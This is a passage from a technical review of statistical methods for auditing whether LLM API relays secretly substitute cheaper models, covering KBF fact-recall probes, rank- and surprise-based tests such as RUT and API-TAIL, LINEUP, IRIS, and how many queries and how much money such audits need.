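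p-value = Σ C(200, i) · p₀^i · (1 − p₀)^(200 − i), summed from i = m to 200

The test is one-sided because a relay that matches the record unusually well is not suspicious. At a 5% significance level, the relay fails if 28 or more answers mismatch. The p-value is 3.6% at 28 mismatches and about 0.1% at 34.

The table shows how often various relays would fail this audit, assuming that a substitute mismatches on half the questions and that the questions are independent.

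| Relay | Expected mismatch rate | Chance of failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, same settings as the reference | 5% | About one in a million |
| Honest, with a system prompt that doubles the mismatches | 10% | 4% |
| Substitutes on 20% of questions | 14% | 53% |
| Substitutes on 30% of questions | 18.5% | 96% |
| Substitutes on every question | 50% | Over 99.9% |

Without such a margin, an honest relay with a 10% mismatch rate failed about half of the earlier 100-question audits.

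Miao and colleagues object that KBF's rule has no unified way to interpret mismatches that fall unevenly across questions. The p-value is valid, but their objection is reasonable. Suppose 20 of the 200 questions are about chemistry, and a relay mismatches on 18 of those but behaves normally on the rest. It would have about 27 mismatches in total and pass, even though 18 out of 20 is strong evidence against it. An auditor who suspects that a relay routes requests by subject should test each subject separately, with enough questions in each.

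### Tests on known models

Fang and colleagues first tested KBF on 16 endpoints where they had fixed the provider to be fairly sure which model was answering. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier. KBF detected all 155 such substitutions, including 12 within the same model family, and raised no false alarms when it compared each endpoint with itself.

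Sixteen honest trials are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. A test that wrongly flags 17% of honest endpoints would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 16.

The next test ran five models in six set-ups, one plain and five that gave the model a role, such as customer-support assistant or medical triage assistant. The temperature ranged from 0 to 0.7, and two set-ups also gave the model retrieved documents. The earlier false-alarm figures for LLMmap and Model Equality Testing under varied settings come from this test. The table includes ZeroPrint, which compares how a model's answers shift when the auditor slightly rewords a prompt.

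| Method | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Detections in 60 substitutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |

The result for Model Equality Testing probably overstates its weakness. It flagged four of the five honest models even in the plain set-up, but only 1 of 16 when endpoints were compared with themselves. The plain set-up used temperature 0, which removes most of the variation this test is designed to measure. KBF's result is still impressive. In a separate test on five routes to Sonnet 4.6, KBF accepted all five, while IRIS, the test based on random numbers, rejected one.

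A system prompt can still cause a false alarm if it interferes with recall. When Fang and colleagues told Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, to give approximate answers, its mismatch rate rose to 20% and KBF flagged it. Telling 15 other models that they were Claude Opus 4.6 caused no false alarms, as all 15 remained consistent with their own earlier answers.

KBF also didn't flag any of nine providers that served quantised copies. An auditor who counts coarse rounding as substitution would need a more sensitive analysis, such as McNemar's test, which uses the individual questions on which the reference and relay disagree. That test distinguished four of the nine providers from their references.

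*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) provides independent evidence from a smaller version of KBF, rebuilt for a different kind of cheating. A relay can forward the first few turns of a conversation to the genuine model and hand the rest to a cheaper one. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so the later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns carried 79% of the input tokens. A KBF audit that asks every question in a fresh conversation would miss the switch.

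Tian therefore put the questions into the fifth turn, 50 per conversation. KBF's rule flagged 97% of the conversations that a substitute had taken over and 3% of the honest ones. The margin was important because a tighter cutoff, set from fresh conversations, would have flagged 25% of honest conversations with Gemma, a Google model, and 11% of those with Qwen3. The method failed completely for OLMo, an open model. OLMo could propose up to 270 facts, but only six had steady answers, far too few for an audit.

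### Detecting partial substitution

KBF normally sends ten questions in one request, so the same model answers all ten. This weakens the test when a relay substitutes another model at random. In the worked example, a relay that substituted on 30% of questions failed the test 96% of the time. If it instead makes that choice once per batch of ten, it fails only about 82% of the time, because an audit of 20 batches sometimes includes few substituted ones.

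Fang and colleagues allowed for this by running 10,000 simulations for each setting, mixing stored answers batch by batch. They compared the relay's mismatches in each batch with the reference's and tested whether the relay had more. The table shows the lowest substitution rate at which the test had 95% power, with one round of questions and with two.

| Claimed model | Substitute | One round | Two rounds |
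| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi-K2 | 35% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi-K2 | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2 | 42% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | 75% | 55% |
| Four claimed models | Budget models | 22–50% | 15–34% |

An earlier version of the paper gave much lower figures, between 5% and 10%, for models substituted for Claude Opus. Its formulas treated each question as if the relay had routed it separately, which probably explains part of the difference. The newer figures are more realistic, and they imply that a relay could replace Sonnet 4.6 with GLM-5 on a third of requests and still pass many audits.

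If the auditor knows which model is the substitute, they can also estimate the substitution rate from the mismatches. Suppose the reference mismatches on 5% of questions, the substitute on 50% and the relay on 14%. Full substitution would add 45 percentage points to the reference's rate, and the relay's rate is 9 points higher, so the estimated substitution rate is 9/45, or 20%. Often the auditor has only a list of possible substitutes. If their mismatch rates run from 35% to 65%, the estimate ranges from 15% to 30%.

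### What KBF found on real relays

Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six relay platforms, and 7 failed. In a wider survey of eleven platforms, 12 of 42 endpoints failed.

Most of the failures were in the most expensive models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 7 of the 10 platforms that offered it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 3 of 11. The only other failures were at 2 of the 5 endpoints for GLM-4.7. All endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed.

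One would expect this pattern from relays that cheat to save money, and it makes a general false-alarm problem less likely. The 16 honest trials could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 17%. At that rate, 28 honest endpoints would produce about five failures, but there would be no obvious reason for them to fall mostly on Claude. Something specific to Claude could still cause false alarms, such as different routes to the model or instructions that relays add only to Claude requests. Fang and colleagues repeated the audit three times for the Claude endpoints with many mismatches on two platforms, but audited the others only once. They describe KBF as a tool for deciding what to investigate further.

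### Would a relay notice the questions?

Each request in KBF's main format lists ten fill-in-the-blank sentences from the same subject under a fixed instruction and asks for numbered answers. This looks different from a question a student might ask a chatbot, such as the boiling point of one chemical. An audit of 400 questions sends 40 of these requests, each about facts that hardly anyone needs.

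Tian tested how easily a simple text classifier could pick out probes among real user requests, which most work on audits doesn't measure. The classifier was trained on identity questions, requests for random numbers, and questions about a model's knowledge and opinions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 98% of probes of those kinds but none of the KBF-style ones. After training on a single KBF-style example, it caught 40% of them, or 18% when Tian placed the questions inside a more natural request.

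The 0% figure is weak reassurance because it shows only that KBF's questions don't resemble older kinds of probe, and a relay operator can read the paper to learn what the new ones look like. The 40% figure means that the distance between these probes and ordinary requests, as defined earlier, is at least 0.39 (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate). A relay would probably do much better with more examples, or with a rule that looks for several blanks in one message.

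Fang and colleagues also tried four formats that read more naturally. With each, KBF detected all ten substitutions and flagged none of five honest endpoints. These tests are very small. A format that produced false alarms 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in five trials. But the results suggest that KBF doesn't depend on its fill-in-the-blank format, so an auditor worried that the check will be recognized has little reason to use that format.

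Auditors can also send the questions through a coding agent. Fang and colleagues did this with three agents, one of which adds about 30 kilobytes of its own instructions to each request. All four combinations of agent and model passed. A request sent this way has the same long preamble as the agent's other requests, but a question about chromosome counts would still be odd coming from a programmer.

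None of these formats helps against a relay that recognises every probe and forwards it to the genuine model.

### Keeping the questions private and current

Li's 1,400 questions are public and the same for every model, so a relay could prepare for them. KBF makes a separate set for each claimed model, and Fang and colleagues advise auditors to keep their sets private and rotate the questions between audits. A relay that spots an audit once can save the questions and send them to the genuine model next time, even if the auditor uses a new account. Making a new set for Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $2 in May 2026.

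Keeping the question set private gives limited protection, because the method is public and the claimed model generates the facts. A relay could run the same procedure on the genuine model and collect its own facts. It is unknown how many of these would also appear in an auditor's private set, but the auditor could make overlap less likely by choosing unusual subject areas.

An audit based on old answers can also fail an honest relay, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Fang and colleagues recorded answers from 16 models in March 2026 and repeated the questions over the following months. After seven weeks, all 16 models were still consistent with their recorded answers. By the ninth week, one large Qwen model's mismatch rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the same shift appeared on its developer's own service. In September, 10 of the 11 models they retested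 were still consistent, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A relay that honestly forwarded every question to GLM-5 would have failed an audit based on the March answers. Asking the reference the same questions again on the day of the audit would reveal the change.

KBF's calculation treats each question as a separate trial, but questions in the same subject or batch may also go wrong together. If the genuine model misreads one instruction, all ten answers in the batch could be wrong. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that auditors repeat the check with fresh questions before acting on a failure. They also suggest recalculating the uncertainty by resampling whole subjects instead of single questions.

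### Subjects that may trigger a safety classifier

Some of KBF's subjects are close to those that providers filter. The half-life of a drug, a chromosome count and the number of rounds in a cipher are all harmless facts, but a cautious classifier might react to the subject, as Anthropic's once did to "What is protein?" Phosphorus oxychloride, from the boiling-point question, is a common industrial chemical that the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists as a precursor.

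The filters for steady answers give some protection, because a question that the reference refuses to answer never enters the set. An honest relay is then at risk of failing mainly if the provider later tightens its classifier or treats the relay's account differently from the auditor's. Sending ten questions at a time increases that risk, since one sensitive question could cause the provider to refuse the whole batch or pass it to a weaker model. In the worked example, an honest relay would fail about half the time if four batches went to a weaker model that mismatches on half the questions.

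Fang and colleagues mention endpoints that refused one question in a batch while answering the others, but they don't seem to report how many questions providers blocked. They counted unusable answers as mismatches in the first version of the method but left them out of some later tests.

Sensitive subjects are easy to leave out of KBF, as advised earlier, because it works with any subject where the answers are numbers and the claimed model repeats them. Astronomy, mathematics, the heights of mountains and the release years of programming languages could replace drugs, chemicals, biology and cryptography. This should make little difference for a strong model, but a weak one such as GPT-4.1-nano, which yielded only 109 questions across all subjects in the first version of the study, might have too few left for an audit.

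## How can everyday user prompts be turned into a test?

Most things people ask a chatbot, such as help with an awkward email, have no single answer for an auditor to record, because the genuine model would write a different email each time. But an auditor who can run the claimed model locally can use it to judge any answer, because a model assigns a probability to every token in a text, whoever wrote it. The auditor can then send a few hundred real user prompts to the endpoint, once each, and check whether the answers look like the claimed model's output.

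The auditor sends the endpoint only ordinary prompts, without repeating any, and runs the heavy computation on their own machine. This requires the model's weights, so these checks work for models with published weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but not for Claude or GPT-6.

### Ranking an answer among the model's own

The Rank-based Uniformity Test (RUT), which Zhu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, works as follows:

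1. The auditor sends a prompt to the endpoint and keeps the one answer that comes back.
2. The local model answers the same prompt 100 times, with the same temperature and length limit.
3. The auditor gives each of the 101 answers a *log-rank score*. For each token in an answer, the local model lists every possible token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the actual tokens' positions in those lists. An answer whose three tokens came 1st, 1st and 8th scores (0 + 0 + 2.08)/3 = 0.69.
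4. The endpoint's answer gets a rank r, which is the share of the local answers that score lower. If it scores higher than 62 of the 100, r is 0.62. A random number settles ties.
5. After doing this for many prompts, the auditor tests whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the claimed model with the same settings, its answer comes from the same source as the other 100, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. A different model tends to choose tokens further down the claimed model's lists, which pushes the ranks towards 1. Zhu and colleagues also tried four other scores, including the plain probability of the answer, and found that log-rank separated models best.

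For the last step, they use the *Cramér–von Mises test*. The auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest rank and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that rank would fall if the spread were perfectly even. Here is a made-up example with five prompts.

| i | Even spread | Endpoint A | Endpoint B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
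| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ω² | | 0.020 | 0.647 |

At a 5% significance level, an endpoint fails if ω² is above about 0.45, so A passes and B fails.

Suppose endpoint A takes its fifth answer from a substitute, and the answer is so strange that its rank rises from 0.93 to 0.99. The result increases only to 0.027. A rank can't go above 1, so a bizarre answer affects the result hardly more than a slightly unusual one. This makes RUT weak when a relay uses a substitute for only a small share of requests.

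### What the rank test detected

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from WildChat in each audit, with a temperature of 0.5 and answers of at most 30 tokens. They simulated 500 audits at each substitution rate and averaged the power over all rates from 0 to 100%. Against copies quantised to 4 bits per number, the average was 64% for Llama-3.2-3B, 59% for Mistral-7B and 39% for Gemma-2-9B. Copies with 8 bits per number were much harder to detect, with an average power of 13% for Llama. For the other two models it was about 5%, which is no better than the false-positive rate.

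RUT detected further training on just 500 harmless examples within the first pass through the data, as it did with harmful ones. When Zhu and colleagues swapped five different models for one another, RUT had more statistical power than Model Equality Testing.

On live services, RUT rejected Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at the provider Nebius and 99% at Novita. It rejected Gemma-2-9B at Nebius in 31% of trials and Mistral-7B at Hugging Face in 19%. As a control, Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on a different type of graphics chip, and RUT rejected them in 6% to 9% of trials. Model Equality Testing rejected the Mistral endpoint in every trial, but only because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

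Nobody knows what Nebius and Novita were running. The high rejection rates show that their Llama answers differed from the local model's, but different settings could have caused that. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues show that RUT also detects changes in temperature and in *top-p*, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. They consider this desirable because a customer who asks for a particular temperature should get it, but it causes false alarms for an auditor who only wants to know which model is running.

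### Allowing for many honest configurations

RUT's null hypothesis is that the endpoint runs the claimed model with exactly the auditor's settings. A broader *composite null hypothesis* is that the endpoint runs the claimed model under one of the legitimate configurations on a list. The auditor can reject this hypothesis only if the answers would be unusual under every configuration on the list.

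Mei and colleagues (2026), at TokenRhythm Technologies, built their test *API-TAIL* around a hypothesis of this kind. Their lists contain 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, a default system prompt, and copies of the model with coarser rounding. The lists also include penalties, which providers use to make a model repeat itself less. A *presence penalty*, for example, lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared in the answer.

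The penalties greatly affected the results. One of the endpoints belonged to the developer of Qwen, the claimed model, and an earlier study by the same team had found that the developer applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. Mei and colleagues' test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of short-answer audits when they left penalties off the list, and in 3.5% when they included them.

API-TAIL's lists also include copies with 4-bit weights, so an auditor who counts such coarse rounding as substitution would have to remove those configurations.

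### How API-TAIL finds individual odd answers

An honest change of settings shifts all the answers a little, whereas a relay that substitutes another model on 10% of requests leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few very odd. API-TAIL relies on this difference.

The auditor starts by measuring how odd each answer is. The *surprise* of a token is s = −log p, where p is the probability that the claimed model gave it. Some surprise is normal, since a poem contains more unlikely words than a sum. The auditor therefore compares the surprise of each answer with what the model's own probabilities lead one to expect:

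z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance of the surprise that the model would produce at that position. z is the answer's *standardised surprise*, which should usually lie between −2 and 2 for the genuine model.

Suppose an answer has 25 tokens, and at every position the claimed model gives one token a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. The model's own answers would contain 2.5 of the unlikely tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An answer with eight of them has a z of (8 − 2.5)/1.5, or about 3.7.

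That answer might still be genuine if the provider uses a higher temperature. At a temperature of about 1.6 instead of 1, the unlikely token's chance rises from 10% to 20%. The model would then produce five unlikely tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and an answer with eight would have a z of only 1.5.

The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so API-TAIL estimates one from the whole batch of answers. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero. A few substituted answers don't change this estimate much. In one of Mei and colleagues' set-ups, it rose from 0.50 to 0.57 when a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers. The fitted temperature can also absorb part of the effect of other settings, such as a system prompt, even though these don't work the same way as temperature.

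Finally, the auditor counts the odd answers, meaning those that still have a z above 3. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model locally and simulates 2,000 honest audits under each configuration on the list. Each configuration's limit is the 95th percentile of its counts, and the endpoint fails if its own count exceeds the largest limit. If the limits were two under the default settings and five with a repetition penalty, an endpoint would fail only with six or more odd answers.

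Each part of the design contributes to the test's power. Without the fitted temperature, the threshold had to cover every legitimate temperature, and power against 10% substitution fell to zero in three of four set-ups. Fitting the temperature by maximum likelihood, the standard method, gives more weight to some answers than others. In one set-up, this raised the threshold from 5 to 10 and cut power from 69% to about 6%. Counting improbable answers without standardising never gave power above 13%.

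The auditor also needs the probabilities of very rare tokens. Some endpoints return the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. When Mei and colleagues used only those, the test's power on long Qwen answers fell from 69% to 8%, so an auditor could not rely on them in place of the weights.

Because the threshold comes from separate prompts, the auditor can use new test prompts in every audit without first collecting reference answers to them. This removes much of the work of using renewable probes. RUT's prompts are just as easy to replace, but the local model has to generate 100 answers to each.

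### Results on honest endpoints

Mei and colleagues used OpenRouter to test 26 endpoints that they had reason to think were honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. Each audit used 200 prompts drawn from WildChat conversations, programming and mathematics, in English and Chinese. No endpoint failed more than 6.9% of its audits.

Nobody could check that the providers of these endpoints were honest. Mei and colleagues selected the endpoints using the providers' documentation and a short test of whether the temperature setting worked. They set aside ten others that used very coarse 4-bit weights, ignored the requested temperature or openly added a system prompt. API-TAIL did much worse on some of these. One Qwen endpoint with its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though adding a documented system prompt is not substitution. The low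 false-positive rate therefore applies to providers whose settings are close to something on the list.

### Controlled and user-like requests

Mei and colleagues sent the same pool of prompts in two ways. In the *controlled protocol*, they fixed the temperature at 0.5 and cut answers off at 30 tokens. In the *user-like protocol*, they left the settings to the provider and allowed up to 400 tokens, as an ordinary customer might. The table shows API-TAIL's power when a substitute answers 10% of 200 requests, with the main substitute for each claimed model listed first.

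| Claimed model | Substitute | Controlled | User-like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
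| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The simulated cheating relay mixed real answers from the substitute model with answers generated locally from the claimed model under each protocol's default settings. The figures might differ for a relay that serves the genuine model with unusual settings.

The user-like protocol usually gave more power, but this doesn't show that resembling a user makes a test more sensitive. The prompts were equally natural in both protocols, which differed in answer length, sampling settings, the list of legitimate configurations and the threshold. An endpoint tested as Qwen needed at least eight odd answers to fail under the controlled protocol, but only six under the user-like one. For Gemma, the number fell from nine to six.

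Length alone could explain much of the gain. In the example with two possible tokens, suppose a substitute picks the unlikely one 20% of the time instead of 10%. Its average z would be about 1.8 for a 30-token answer, too low to count as odd, but 6.7 for a 400-token answer. To find out how much each change contributed, someone would have to vary them one at a time, for example by allowing 400 tokens while keeping the temperature at 0.5.

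User-like requests are also preferable because they may be harder for a relay to recognise as tests. Few customers cut every answer off after 30 tokens, so a relay could look for that limit and ignore the prompt's wording. Zhu and colleagues' audits have the same weakness, because they combine real user prompts with a 30-token limit. Mei and colleagues did not measure how easily a relay could recognise their requests.

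The exception in the table is the previous version of Qwen, served by its own developer. Under the user-like protocol, API-TAIL never detected it at a rate of 10%, and detected it in only 7% of audits at a rate of 25%. Sending 400 requests instead of 200 didn't help. Yet the test usually detected the same version when another provider served it.

Mei and colleagues don't explain this result. The developer's default settings may have caused it, since the user-like protocol leaves settings to the provider. API-TAIL counts only answers that are too surprising, so settings that make a substitute's text more predictable would help hide it. A dishonest relay could choose such settings on purpose. It could also score each of the substitute's answers with the claimed model and discard the odd ones, although this would reduce its savings. RUT has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge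 that a relay could redirect the prompts most likely to produce unusual scores.

### Why the same rank test scored zero

Mei and colleagues also ran RUT, but only under the controlled protocol, and found that it had no power to detect 10% substitution by the main substitutes. This seems hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' results. Two other teams have run the test.

| Who ran RUT | Settings the threshold allowed for | False positives | Detection |
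| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues, its inventors | The auditor's own | 6–9% on a different chip | 86–90% for hidden harmful instructions, averaged over all rates |
| Wang and colleagues | The auditor's own | 2 of 36 with no change, 8 of 15 with an added system message | All 630 pairs of different models |
| Chen and colleagues | The auditor's own | 5% with no system prompt, 37% and 35% with two harmless ones | 72% for padded answers, averaged over all rates |
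| Mei and colleagues | 16 to 18 configurations | At most 0.3% | 0% at a substitution rate of 10% |

The last three teams were comparing RUT with their own methods, so each had some interest in RUT doing badly. But their findings are consistent with each other and with what Zhu and colleagues report about temperature. When its threshold is based on one configuration, RUT detects almost any difference, including harmless ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, false positives rose with the length of the added message, from one of the five models with a single space to all five with a customer-service prompt. The effect varies a lot between models. Chen and colleagues' two harmless prompts led RUT to reject Ministral-3-14B in 97% and nearly 100% of audits, but left the rate for Qwen3-14B at about 5%.

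Mei and colleagues raised RUT's threshold until none of the configurations on their list caused frequent false alarms, but RUT then failed to detect the substitution. If a substitute's answers have an average rank of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and a relay uses it for 10% of requests, the average rank across the audit is 0.53. A system prompt that raises the rank of every genuine answer by 0.03 produces the same average. The Cramér–von Mises test uses the whole distribution of ranks, but both changes are small, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging one will probably miss the other. API-TAIL can separate them better because it measures how extreme each answer is.

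The two sets of power figures also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues averaged over every substitution rate from 0 to 100%. A test that missed every substitution below a rate of 11% and caught every one above it would average 89% power. RUT is bound to be weak at low rates because its signal, like that of Model Equality Testing, shrinks with the square of the substitution rate. At a rate of 10%, the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many prompts as at full substitution.

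Zero power at a 10% rate therefore doesn't mean that a recalibrated RUT would miss a relay that replaces the model on every request. Mei and colleagues also had to adapt the test slightly, and used larger and newer models than Zhu and colleagues. RUT is still a reasonable choice for an auditor who knows the provider's exact settings and wants to detect any departure from them. For a relay with unknown settings, API-TAIL is the better choice, even though its developers produced nearly all the evidence for it.

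### A version for models with private weights

Tian adapted the rank test to models whose weights are private. The test, LINEUP, uses the official endpoint as the reference and works on the turns of an ordinary conversation. At each turn the auditor wants to check, LINEUP compares the relay's reply with four replies from the official model to the same conversation so far. A text classifier scores how closely each of the five replies resembles the claimed model's writing.

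An honest reply has a one-in-five chance of coming last, so a single turn proves little, but the chance of coming last four times in a row is 0.16%. LINEUP converts the position in each turn into a p-value and combines the p-values. After checking four turns in tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and detected 81% of those that a substitute had taken over. The repeated requests go to the official endpoint, so the relay receives only a normal conversation.

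The official replies have to continue the same conversation because earlier turns influence how a model writes. When DeepSeek took over a conversation that Sonnet had begun, it imitated Sonnet's style, and a text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%. The genuine model's answers also change over a long conversation. When Tian ran Model Equality Testing with reference answers from fresh conversations, it wrongly rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of repetitions.

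LINEUP's false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the relay and the official endpoint use the same sampling settings and the same amount of reasoning. The auditor can set these for the official model but can't see what the relay uses. A relay that adds a system prompt to the genuine model could therefore fail LINEUP, as it could fail RUT.

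## How much traffic and money does a check need?

Most of the recorded audits cost less than a dollar in API charges. A check's *friction* includes this money, the number of requests, the time they take, local computing, and any special access the auditor needs. An auditor can usually reduce friction only by giving up some accuracy.

### What audits have cost

The cheapest identity checks use requests for a single token. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) sent 165 models a total of about 326,000 simple requests for random choices. This cost under $35, or about a hundredth of a cent per request. The table compares this check with three from earlier sections.

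| Check | Requests to the tested endpoint | API charges per audit | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KBF, GPT-6 Astra | At least 54 | $0.67 | September 2026 |
| KBF, Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 69 | $0.24 | March 2026 |
| API-TAIL | 200 | $0.007 to $0.155 | October 2026 |
| Miao and colleagues' short lists | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 | September 2026 |
| Bruckner's one-token requests | About 120 | About $0.01 | July 2026 |

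These figures leave out much of the work. API-TAIL also needs the model's weights and two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. In May 2026, Fang and colleagues spent $7.07 on KBF question sets for six flagship models, from $0.31 for a Qwen model to $2.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The set for Opus 4.6 cost more than eight times as much as an audit of that model, so an auditor who makes new questions for every audit pays mostly for the questions.

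Access can be a bigger obstacle than price. KBF needs the official endpoint as a reference, and the programmer in China who buys Claude through a relay can't get an official account. Someone elsewhere would have to run the audit and publish the result.

A very cheap check may also be too inaccurate to act on. With about 120 one-token requests, Bruckner's check had an *equal error rate* of 10.6%, meaning the error rate at the threshold where honest endpoints fail as often as substitutes pass. Using the full set of questions, for which Bruckner collected about 2,000 answers per model, lowered the rate only to 7.3%. More requests reduce errors caused by chance, but they don't help when two models answer alike or when the same model answers differently at two providers.

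### What a smaller audit misses

A small audit fits easily within a provider's rate limits. It also takes little capacity from other customers, which is the reason Fang and colleagues give for keeping their own request volumes low. A small audit is also harder to recognise. In the earlier example of a relay that counts short requests, sending 50 requests instead of 200 would cut the share of auditors the relay catches from about 91% to 70%, and raise the share of customers it wrongly flags from 7% to 20%.

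Sending fewer requests also reduces power. The table shows how often API-TAIL detected the previous version of Qwen, served by a third-party provider, when the auditor sent user-like requests.

| Substitution rate | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| 25% | 82% | 98% | Over 99% |

One hundred requests were enough to detect substitution with 99% power when a DeepSeek model replaced the expected model in 10% of requests. The number of requests an audit needs depends on which substitute the relay uses and how often, and the auditor knows neither in advance.

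### Why rare substitution takes so many queries

Suppose an auditor asks for a random colour. The substitute says "blue" half the time, and the claimed model never does. If the relay substitutes at a rate r, each query has a probability of r/2 of returning "blue", and one such answer exposes the relay. The chance that n queries return no "blue" at all is

(1 − r/2)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn/2)

For a 95% chance of catching the relay, the chance of missing it has to fall to 5%. This happens when rn/2 is about 3, so the auditor needs about 6/r queries.

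Now suppose the claimed model also says "blue" 20% of the time. A single "blue" proves nothing, so the auditor has to count them. The relay's expected share of "blue" answers is 20% plus 30% of r, which gives 0.3rn extra ones in n queries. By chance alone, the count varies with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4√n. To keep both the false-positive rate and the chance of a miss at 5%, the extra answers must amount to about 3.3 standard deviations:

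0.3rn ≈ 3.3 × 0.4√n, so n ≈ 19/r²

| Substitution rate | Claimed model never says "blue" | Claimed model says "blue" 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 20 queries | 210 queries |
| 10% | 60 queries | 1,900 queries |
| 3% | 200 queries | 21,000 queries |

When the rate falls by a factor of ten, the auditor needs ten times as many queries in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second. In the second case, the extra answers grow in proportion to the number of queries, n, but the noise grows only in proportion to √n, so the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the rate.

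The first case takes fewer requests to the relay, but the auditor has to establish that the claimed model almost never says "blue". To keep the false-positive rate of a 200-query audit at or below 5%, the claimed model can say it at most about once in 4,000 answers. To be 95% confident of that, the auditor would need about 12,000 reference answers without a single "blue". The relay doesn't see the requests for these answers, but the auditor still has to pay for them.

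### Setting the number of queries in advance

IRIS, the test based on random numbers and strings, estimates how many queries an audit needs before the auditor contacts the relay. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the procedure for a relay suspected of replacing the model on every request:

1. The auditor sends the reference and a list of possible substitutes a few kinds of request, such as a coin toss, a number from 1 to 100, or a string of 16 zeros and ones. This is a *labelled pilot*, because the auditor knows which model gave each answer.
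2. A classifier learns to score how unlike the reference each answer is, using features such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs of repeated digits are.
3. The auditor averages the scores over small batches of up to four answers, and measures how often a batch from the reference looks odder than one from a substitute.
4. This error falls exponentially as batches grow, so the auditor can extend the trend to find the number of queries that would make it small enough.
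5. The auditor picks the kind of request that needs the fewest queries, then fixes that number and the pass mark. Only then does the relay receive its first query.

For example, if the error is 20% with one answer, 10% with two, 5% with three and 2.5% with four, it halves with each extra answer. It would be 1.25% with five answers and about 0.6% with six, so an auditor who wants less than 1% needs six. IRIS uses a cautious estimate of the slope because extending the trend tends to give slightly optimistic results.

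Fixing the number of queries beforehand lets the auditor work out what the audit will cost and prevents them from adding queries until an honest relay happens to fail. Alternatively, a sequential test lets the auditor check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In simulations with a 30% substitution rate, one such test stopped after an average of 28 queries for one substitute and 68 for another, and flagged fewer than 1% of honest streams.

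In a test on six Qwen models of different sizes, IRIS fitted the number of queries to each pair of models. With an average of about nine queries, it reached its accuracy target for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number.

The results for partial substitution are harder to interpret. Across 17 models on OpenRouter, Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that IRIS can detect substitution rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% with roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries. The number halves whenever the rate doubles, as in the "never" case above. But these figures measure how well the scores rank streams with substitution above those without it for a typical pair of models, with no fixed false-positive rate. The test an auditor would run used 80 queries and detected a 30% substitution rate 85% of the time, but a 10% rate only 30% of the time. These averages also leave out 54 of the 272 pairs,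 which the researchers set aside because the models' answers were too similar.

The query budget was also too small for most pairs. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin aimed for 90% power at a 30% substitution rate, IRIS set an average budget of 112 queries. Power averaged 73% with these budgets, and only 18% of the pairs reached 90%. They attribute the shortfall to the small pilot, which had about 33 answers per pair for setting the thresholds. An auditor should treat a query budget based on a pilot of that size as a minimum.

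### When honest providers look different

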